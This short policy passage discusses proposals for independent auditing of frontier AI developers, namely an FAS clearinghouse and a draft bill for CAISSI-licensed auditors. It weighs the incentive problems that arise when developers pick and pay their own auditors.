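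The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims "rely entirely" on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, because AISI is neither an AI company nor a vendor, but the objection fits much of the private market. The federation proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. A draft bill in Congress, which Transformer describes, would instead have CAISSI license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

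Licensing would keep out incompetent auditors, but if developers could still choose among the licensed ones, an auditor known to be lenient would get more work. A clearinghouse could avoid this by collecting fees from developers and assigning the auditor itself. It would also need the power to publish the results, because a developer would otherwise want to keep an unfavourable audit private.
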